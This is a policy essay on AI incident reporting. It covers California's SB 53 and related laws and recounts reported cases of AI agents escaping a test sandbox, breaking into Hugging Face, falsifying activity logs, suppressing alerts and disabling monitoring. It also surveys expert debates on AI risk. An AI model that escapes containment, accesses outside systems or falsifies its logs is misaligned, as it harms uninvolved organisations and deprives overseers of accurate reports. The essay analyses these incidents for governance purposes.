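In September 2025, four current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents about the company's research on virtual reality. They alleged that Meta had tightened its rules on sensitive research, including research on children, weeks after Haugen's disclosures. They said Meta's lawyers reviewed and sometimes blocked studies of harm to young users, and that the company advised researchers either to involve lawyers so that legal privilege would protect their work or to describe their findings in vaguer terms.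 Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, said a manager had ordered the deletion of a recording in which a German teenager described adults making sexual advances to a younger brother in virtual reality.

Meta denied suppressing research. It said the allegations relied on a few examples chosen to fit a false narrative. It also said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division, including young people's safety and well-being, and that privacy laws require it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

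The number of studies suggests that Meta had not simply stopped investigating, but it doesn't rule out the allegation that lawyers influenced which questions researchers asked and how they described the answers. Privacy law could explain the deletion of one recording, but not advice to use vague language. Outsiders could judge the allegation better if they saw the proposals for these studies before and after legal review, along with the proposals that Meta rejected.

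If the allegations are right, Haugen's disclosures told the public about one set of findings but made later findings less likely to exist in a usable form. Public criticism can similarly discourage AI developers from publishing unfavourable results. OpenAI and Anthropic publish many such results voluntarily, and critics and plaintiffs' lawyers can quote them against the companies, while a developer that publishes nothing avoids this.

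### When disclosure works

Disclosure is more useful when companies report figures that outsiders can compare. The Toxics Release Inventory let a journalist rank factories by their releases of the same chemical. AI developers mostly design their own tests, so outsiders learn little by comparing one company's rate of misbehaviour with another's. OpenAI gave no rates when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A regulator could require a small set of common measures, but would have to change the test questions often enough to stop developers from training for them.

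For disclosure to work, somebody also has to see the figures and be able to act on them. The mine safety records had little visible effect on investors until they appeared in financial reports, and the water utilities that improved were those that had to mail their reports to customers. For AI, a business choosing between models may be a better audience than the general public, because it can withhold money and has staff who can read the results. But a business will mostly care about risks to itself. It has little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon, so a regulator has to be the audience for such dangers.

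The disclosed figures also have to be true. Inspectors visit mines, and a serious injury is hard to hide. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, by contrast, left companies to decide what counted as a substantial risk, and the EPA had no routine way to learn what was in their files. Polinsky and Shavell note that a government can compel testimony under oath and demand documents, which private auditors can't do. A regulator could use those powers each year to check a sample of AI developers' reports against their internal test records.

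Finally, companies need a duty to look for dangers. Laws such as California's SB 53 require AI developers to report certain incidents, but a developer can't report an incident it never detected. A testing duty could name the dangers a developer must investigate and let it choose the method, provided it explains the choice to a regulator. This would avoid the narrowness of the bicycle-brake rule. The developer could still choose a weak method, so the regulator would need staff who could recognise one and the power to reject it.

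## AI incident-reporting laws and the Hugging Face breach

California was the first American state to impose broad safety and transparency duties on frontier developers. Its law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the servers of the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. A state official told legislators in August that the breach fell below the law's reporting threshold, so most of what the public knows about it came from sources other than reports under SB 53.

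### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer measures catastrophic risk, judges its safeguards, protects unreleased models and responds to incidents. The developer writes the framework and can change it, but must publish any material change within 30 days and give a reason.

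A large developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. The system card that companies already issue can serve as this report. The developer may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details if it describes what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years.

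Large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The duty covers internal use because models can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses them. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal that both developers and members of the public can use to report incidents. The state's public records law does not cover the summaries or the incident reports.

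A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
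- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to defeat its controls or monitoring, if this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and also "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Only the deception trigger can apply before anyone is harmed.

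From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form. The attorney general will do the same for whistleblowers' disclosures (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). So few companies train models of this size that Cal OES may have to leave out most details to keep the companies anonymous. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the law's transparency and reporting rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

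### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. OpenAI had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The Midas Project said OpenAI released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

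OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report issued with the model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, notes that OpenAI also acknowledged having no definitive test of this ability and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous.

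OpenAI disclosed how it had interpreted its framework, but only in the report published with the model, too late for anyone to object before its release. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so a court might have to decide what OpenAI's wording meant.

No court has done so. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation in February, and there was no public finding or penalty by early December. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published both documents. But a developer that worries about such complaints can write a vaguer framework. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, said SB 53 sets a low minimum standard, since a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it.

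### The breach and the Assembly hearing

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had turned off safeguards that normally prevent cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and an unreleased prototype. Agents running on these models left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's servers to look for the test's answers. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) cites an account that dates the agents' activity on the internet to 9–13 July.

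Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

Two Assembly committees had already scheduled a hearing on AI and cybersecurity for 10 August. John Lindsay of OpenAI told them the company had found no evidence that anyone had taken its customers' data or gained broad access to the data of Hugging Face's customers. OpenAI had stopped the tests and redesigned its test environment. When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked about gaps in SB 53, Lindsay said he could not yet classify the incident legally and offered to return to the question after the investigation.

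Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the committees that the information about the recent breaches came from voluntary disclosure. Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state's portal had received any reports. Snow said Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He did not say that any report had arrived.

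### Why the threshold was not met

Three of SB 53's four reporting triggers clearly didn't apply. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but the law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and nobody has reported an injury. The trigger for access to model weights also requires death or injury. The known damage from the breach was nowhere near $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk had materialised.

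It is harder to say whether the breach met the deception trigger. Mission Local (2026) reports that outside investigators from METR later found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. That could count as using deception to defeat a developer's monitoring.

OpenAI could argue that the breach happened during an evaluation, but the law excludes evaluations only from its deception trigger, and only if they are designed to bring out deception. OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, so the exclusion doesn't cover it, although KQED describes the law as expressly excluding this kind of test. The agents had also left the test environment by the time they reached Hugging Face.

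A better argument for OpenAI is that the deception did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents were trying to get test answers, Hugging Face stopped them within days, and OpenAI had removed safeguards that its products have. But SB 53 names a cyberattack without human oversight as one route to catastrophe, and an attack that causes less than $1 billion in damage can still show that a later one might cause that much. Snow himself told the committees that these were the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models autonomously breaking into the live systems of uninvolved organisations.

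Snow did not say which triggers Cal OES had considered. Bauer-Kahan described the threshold for loss of control as 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, although a single injury is enough. The Assembly's briefing paper omitted deception from its summary of reportable incidents. METR published its findings only in late August, so Snow may not have known about the falsified logs. Cal OES told Mission Local afterwards that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That statement is correct, but it doesn't explain why falsified logs and an attack on another company do not meet the deception trigger.

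The office's reading of this clause could influence AI governance outside California. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that the state's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

### What other laws would have required

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As later amended, the act closely follows SB 53's definition of an incident, so it would leave the same doubt about whether the Hugging Face breach counts as one. Its reporting deadline of 72 hours is shorter than SB 53's, but it applies only to events that meet the definition.

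The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents", which it defines mainly by harm to people, property, infrastructure or the environment. Its voluntary code of practice adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. OpenAI has signed the code, so it may have owed the European AI Office a report, but it is not publicly known whether it sent one.

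Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. Its list of incidents resembles SB 53's, but a loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Trahan's office. The breach would probably have qualified, depending on how regulators and courts interpreted "loss of control".

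| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and code of practice | FRONTIER Act (US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Injury or death, catastrophic harm, or deception that shows greater catastrophic risk | Close to SB 53 | Mainly serious harm; the code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches | Access to weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, or deception that shows greater catastrophic risk |
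| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | New Commerce Department official; states can opt in |
| Publication of incidents | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | Yearly report by the office | No general duty | None specified in the sponsor's summary |
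| Verification | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit | Commission can demand documents and evaluate models; code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Yearly audits for large developers; continuing outside assessment for the largest |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day for reporting failures |
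| Status | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Duties began in August 2025; enforcement powers date from August 2026 | Introduced in July 2026; no record of passage |

The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risk. Trahan's office says the bill targets the California and New York laws and one in Illinois. The federal rule would cover more incidents than California's law does, but California could no longer write a stricter one. The bill also doesn't give the official who receives the reports power to subpoena further evidence, so a developer could comply with a short account that leaves the hardest questions unanswered.

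### Disclosure by choice

The breach led other companies to look for similar incidents. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and announced on 30 July that it had found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the Assembly hearing that the models had reached the internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator. One of the models was below frontier level, so Guru suggested reconsidering SB 53's computing-power threshold.

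Meta also disclosed an incident before the hearing. This supports KQED's earlier warning, in July, that silence from companies such as Meta and Google DeepMind did not prove they had nothing to report.

OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate the Hugging Face breach. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how effectively it had responded. Calvin praised their report but said it revealed little about OpenAI's organisational failures. Investigators with a subpoena could have asked what managers learned in May and why testing continued.

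In August OpenAI called for SB 53 to be amended to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The requirement would cover an attack that injured nobody. But the proposal, as Engadget quotes it, concerns monitoring, and a company can monitor its models without telling the state what it finds.

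OpenAI then introduced its own disclosure framework in September. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri later described a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. Also in September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the US Census Bureau. A company's own framework can lead to disclosure of incidents that SB 53 does not cover, but the company can also narrow its scope.

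Other information became public without OpenAI's help. In early September, Reuters linked the company to a previously undisclosed May incident in which agents hijacked a German website.

### The late notice to Australia

The most serious delay came after an OpenAI agent entered the Australian Medicare portal in June. OpenAI waited to finish its investigation, and the Australian government learned of the entry only in September.

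SB 53 lets a developer file a first report before its investigation is finished and amend it later. That would not have helped Australia, because the incident probably wasn't reportable, given that nobody was injured, and any report would have gone to California. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments or the organisation whose system the model entered.

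Unlike Hugging Face, the Australian agencies apparently didn't detect their intruders. Victims who don't know about an attack can't protect their data or check for damage, so they depend on the developer to tell them. A duty to notify victims within a few days would address this more directly than any report to a regulator in another country.

### California's response

On 9 September, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Both could improve audits, but CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports no change to which incidents developers must disclose.

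On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. It revived parts of SB 1047, the stricter bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order called for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Wiener was defending his own bill, which no court or agency ever had to interpret.

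The California Assembly held a hearing on the results of SB 53 on 27 October (California Assembly, *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*, 2026). Leathley's *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026) reported the next day that legislators had questioned AI executives and experts and wanted a "comprehensive" set of safeguards. There is no record of the reporting threshold being amended since then.

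### The subpoena and the lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta had more power to obtain information than Cal OES. He opened an investigation into the breach and announced on 30 September that his office had subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving its models. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information and had already notified the affected organisations.

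On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint alleges that the company misled the public about safety and that it tested models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, though it knew they were dangerous. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a community. The state can argue both claims without showing that the breach met SB 53's threshold.

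The suit also made public that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". These are losses of control that OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been trivial. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them, so outsiders can't yet tell how many were serious.

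According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support the claim that the problem is widespread, but they don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents were escaping.

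Bonta's complaint against OpenAI also cites the company's own October report that agents inside OpenAI had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to install monitoring and secure test environments, and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $200,000, but it could count violations another way, such as by the number of misleading statements. The court orders would probably affect OpenAI more than penalties on that scale. No court had ruled on the allegations when the press reported the suit.

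### Harm and near misses

There is no known official report under SB 53 on any of these breaches. Cal OES keeps reports confidential, so one could exist, but Snow gave no sign of it when asked. The Midas Project used documents made public under the law to compare OpenAI's conduct with its promises. The breaches came to light through a victim, voluntary announcements, journalists and a foreign government, and the number of incidents came from the attorney general's inquiry.

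A threshold based on harm makes reporting depend partly on luck. If an agent escapes from a test, enters a hospital's network and injures a patient by disrupting a machine, SB 53 requires the developer to report it. The developer may not have to report the same escape if the agent doesn't disrupt the machine, even though the same controls failed and the next escape could injure someone. Harm is easier to establish than a near miss, and the threshold spares officials from reading about minor faults, but it also means they learn of a weakness only after it has hurt someone.

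A rule for near misses could instead require a report whenever a model enters another organisation's system without permission, whatever it does there. Anthropic found three such cases in about 141,000 test records, and a small office could probably read all the reports even if every one of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control counted. Reports would be less useful if the rule also covered every attempt that a developer's controls had blocked.

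The rule would need to come with a duty to search for incidents. Anthropic found its cases only when it searched old records after another company's announcement. Compulsory monitoring, which OpenAI has proposed, would help. So would lower penalties for prompt reports, as they did when American chemical companies handed over thousands of old studies.

SB 53's deadline would have made little difference to when the public learned of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI announced it 12 days after the agents' activity on the internet began, within the 15 days the law allows. The lack of an earlier warning mattered more. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, the same month its agents hijacked the German website, and a near-miss rule could have brought the hijacking to Cal OES's attention weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Cal OES could then have asked OpenAI what it planned to change,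 but SB 53 would not have let it order the company to stop testing.

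## Published debates between experts

Officials can learn what a model did from an incident report, but experts can interpret the same event very differently. Some will see the Hugging Face breach as the result of one badly isolated test, and others as a sign that capable models will bypass any limits they can in pursuit of a goal. Since the 1960s, scientists and governments have tried to make such disagreements useful by holding public debates and recording the results. Organisers rarely measured whether these debates changed anyone's mind, and two American governments used hand-picked critics to make a view they already favoured seem more credible.

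### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution, later known as the "science court", for judging scientific disputes that bear on public policy. Kantrowitz wanted to separate questions of fact from questions of value, keep the scientists who argue apart from those who judge, and publish the findings. In 1976 a presidential task force drew up a procedure for testing the idea.

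Each side's case manager, an expert advocate, would submit a list of factual statements. The judges would be scientists from other fields who could follow the evidence but had no position to defend, and they would remove any statement that contained a value judgment. If one case manager challenged one of the other's statements, the two would debate it in a public hearing. The court would then publish the facts that both sides accepted, the judges' opinions on the disputed facts, and a list of questions that nobody yet knew enough to answer, but it would not recommend a policy.

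In a case about GPT-6.1 Astra, the court could have considered whether the model exceeded its instructions in more than, say, 2% of test runs, but not whether it was too unsafe to release, because that depends on how much risk people should accept. The court would have needed OpenAI's unpublished failure rates.

Opponents thought the science court was unworkable and would get in the way of both science and politics. *The Proposed “Science Court”*, a 1977 article in the *Michigan Law Review*, defended Kantrowitz's model against some of this criticism and suggested refinements. The burden of proof is a harder problem, because harm is easier to demonstrate than its absence. Mazur (1981) makes this point about technology disputes in general in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, and it also applies to a model's safeguards. The wording of a claim can therefore decide the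 case. An AI developer would want the judges to ask whether anyone has shown that its model can help build a weapon, while its critics would want them to ask whether the developer has shown that it can't.

The best-known attempt to use a science court came from a dispute over a high-voltage power line in west-central Minnesota. Farmers objected to the line crossing their fields and feared it would harm their health. The state held hearings, rejected the health claims and let construction proceed, and the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the decision, according to MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset* (2020). MNopedia's *Power line controversy* records that the protesters' newsletter called for a science court and a moratorium on construction in December 1977.

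The science court never sat, probably in part because of its timing. The power companies already had a final ruling in their favour, so they had little to gain from reopening the health question and would have lost money by stopping work. The farmers had already lost one official inquiry into the facts, and no finding about health could have resolved their objection to having the line on their land. Some protesters damaged construction equipment, and in January 1978 the governor sent in the State Patrol. A science court might have done more good before the state approved the route, when its findings could still have influenced the decision.

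### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes a more recent experiment that tested whether experts who disagree about AI can persuade each other in private. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, before any of the models discussed above existed, 22 people read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls.

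Eleven participants were "concerned" specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other members of the effective altruism movement had recommended them. The other eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

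The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, but the debate may have had little to do with this. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Both also thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed humans in every relevant area, how often it would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Their starting assumptions differed too. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly,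 as it usually has, while the concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

The institute asked both groups to look for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, or a group like it, would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. In one of their illustrations, a sceptic's estimate of 1% falls to 0.4% if a worrying event doesn't happen and rises to 3.4% if it does, which is still far below the concerned group's estimates.

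The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The events of 2026, such as the Hugging Face breach, come much closer to this than anything available in 2023. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would test whether evidence can change experts' views after argument failed to.

An earlier, longer tournament had much the same result. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters did not materially change either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their view when nobody will be able to check their forecast for decades. Scientists who design a joint experiment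 with a rival have a result to respond to within months, and they can be more flexible. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had done this, about 34% reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating and 41% said it was complicated.

People can also agree about what to do without agreeing on the odds. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI argued something similar when Julie Menin asked the companies in New York to quantify the risk (Associated Press, *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council*, 2026). Dwyer said it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". It let OpenAI avoid giving a number, but the sceptic's comment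 suggests that Dwyer's argument had some merit.

### How audiences respond

Many people in the audience at public debates have not thought about the subject for long. On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against. At the start, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Munk Debates (2023) reported that 3% had changed their opinions by the end, while Global Nerdy, a technology blog, reported a 4% gain for the side against the motion.

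The winner was the side that gained votes, so the sceptics won even though nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. Switches in opposite directions cancel out in the totals, so the totals don't show how many people changed sides. The motion gave no probability or date, so someone who put the risk at 2% and someone who put it at 60% could both have voted for it.

A Harvard event in March 2026 had a larger effect. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes and then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35. They surveyed the audience before and after, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports matched answers from 89 people. These respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause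 extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Newcomers accounted for much of the increase. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The sample was small, the participants had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and one of the researchers was the speaker. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later. Still, the Munk Debate audience, which heard two speakers on each side, moved slightly towards the sceptics, while this audience, which heard mainly from Soares, moved towards his view. The contrast suggests that newcomers may respond to the choice of speakers as much as to the evidence, which would give organisers considerable influence.

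### Opinion polls around the autumn hearings

Millions of people could follow the AI hearings of autumn 2026 in the news, so the hearings' effect on public opinion might appear in national polls. Americans were already growing warier of AI before the hearings. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that in 2021 about two people were more concerned than excited about AI for every one who was more excited than concerned. By June 2026, the ratio was more than five to one.

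Roser also warns that small changes in wording can shift the answers, and polls about extinction support this. YouGov asked about it in April 2023. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported another poll from early summer 2026, and Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) covered one conducted for Politico. Three more were published within a few weeks of the New York hearing on 5 October, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

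| When | Source | Answer | Share of Americans polled |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | Jain | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% of voters |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Blaze Media | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or poses a significant risk of it | 37% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
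| 30 September–5 October 2026 | Reuters | AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future | 62% of voters |
| 9–13 October 2026 | ABC News | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

None of these pollsters asked the same question shortly before and shortly after the New York hearing. Far more people will call themselves concerned about a danger than will call it a high risk, so the fall from 73% to 33% doesn't mean that the hearing reassured people. The Reuters question offers the best comparison over time. About 62% had also given that answer in August 2025, so a year of incidents, resignations and warnings had barely changed that share by the day of the hearing.

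In September, when Coxon's resignation was in the news, 39% of Americans polled thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In a poll of 1,277 people, that difference could be chance.

How worried people are about AI may matter less than how highly they rank it among political issues. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. A debate that made voters more worried about AI without making them rank it higher might put little extra pressure on developers or politicians.

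### Team B

Governments can also stage a debate by appointing critics of their own experts. In the mid-1970s the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed US intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. In 1976 the Director of Central Intelligence, George Bush, let outsiders examine the secret data and write competing assessments. Two of their panels studied technical questions, and a third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. The three panels became known as Team B.

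In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence praised the technical panels, which had a real exchange with the agencies' analysts and made useful corrections. But it found that the choice of members for the panel on objectives had "predetermined" the outcome, because they all held similar views. The agencies weakened their side by sending fairly junior analysts to face well-known and articulate opponents. One-sided accounts then leaked to the press. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimates bleaker.

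Two other senators defended the Team B exercise. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose critics who disagreed with the official estimates, since the purpose was to find out why those estimates had been misleading. Malcolm Wallop pointed out that the agencies had repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. He also objected that the committee had refused to say whose estimates were correct, because he considered accuracy the most important measure of an estimate's quality. A sympathetic introduction in NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the Team B report, argues that some of the analytical faults the report criticised persist today.

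Moynihan proposed judging each side by how well it predicted events, and Team B does poorly on that test. Team B's panel on Soviet objectives held that the Soviet Union intended to surpass the United States in strategic arms and was already doing so. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, which is critical of Team B, says that Soviet military production had begun to stagnate by the mid-1970s and that Team B dismissed the evidence. The panel had noticed a real error in earlier estimates but overcorrected, and none of its members was inclined to object.

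The technical panels probably did better because new data could prove them wrong, whereas a foreign government's intentions are much harder to check. Disputes about AI have a similar split. Reviewers can test whether a model can evade monitoring, but they have to rely on interpretation to judge whether it has hidden aims. A one-sided panel could therefore make larger errors about a model's aims without anyone being able to show it.

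### The climate working group

In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked five scientists to write a critical review of the effects of greenhouse gas emissions. Their July report questioned how severe global warming is and broke with the broad scientific consensus, according to *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Friedman reported in the *New York Times* that Lee Zeldin, who runs the Environmental Protection Agency, relied on the group's work when he proposed scrapping the "endangerment finding". The agency's power to regulate climate pollution rests on that scientific finding.

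Wright defended the Climate Working Group as a way to open up a one-sided debate and said he had not controlled its conclusions. The Energy Department invited public comments on the group's report after releasing it. Wright's argument is much like the one Moynihan made for Team B, and it has some merit, since a panel whose members all accept a consensus is unlikely to find its weak points.

Critics replied that the group was set up to manufacture doubt in support of a decision the administration had already made. The group met at least 18 times in secret, according to SEJ's *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*. The Environmental Defense Fund sued with the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had challenged the Atomic Energy Commission over reactor cooling in the 1970s. They relied on a 1972 law that requires federal advisory committees to hold open meetings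 and represent a balance of viewpoints.

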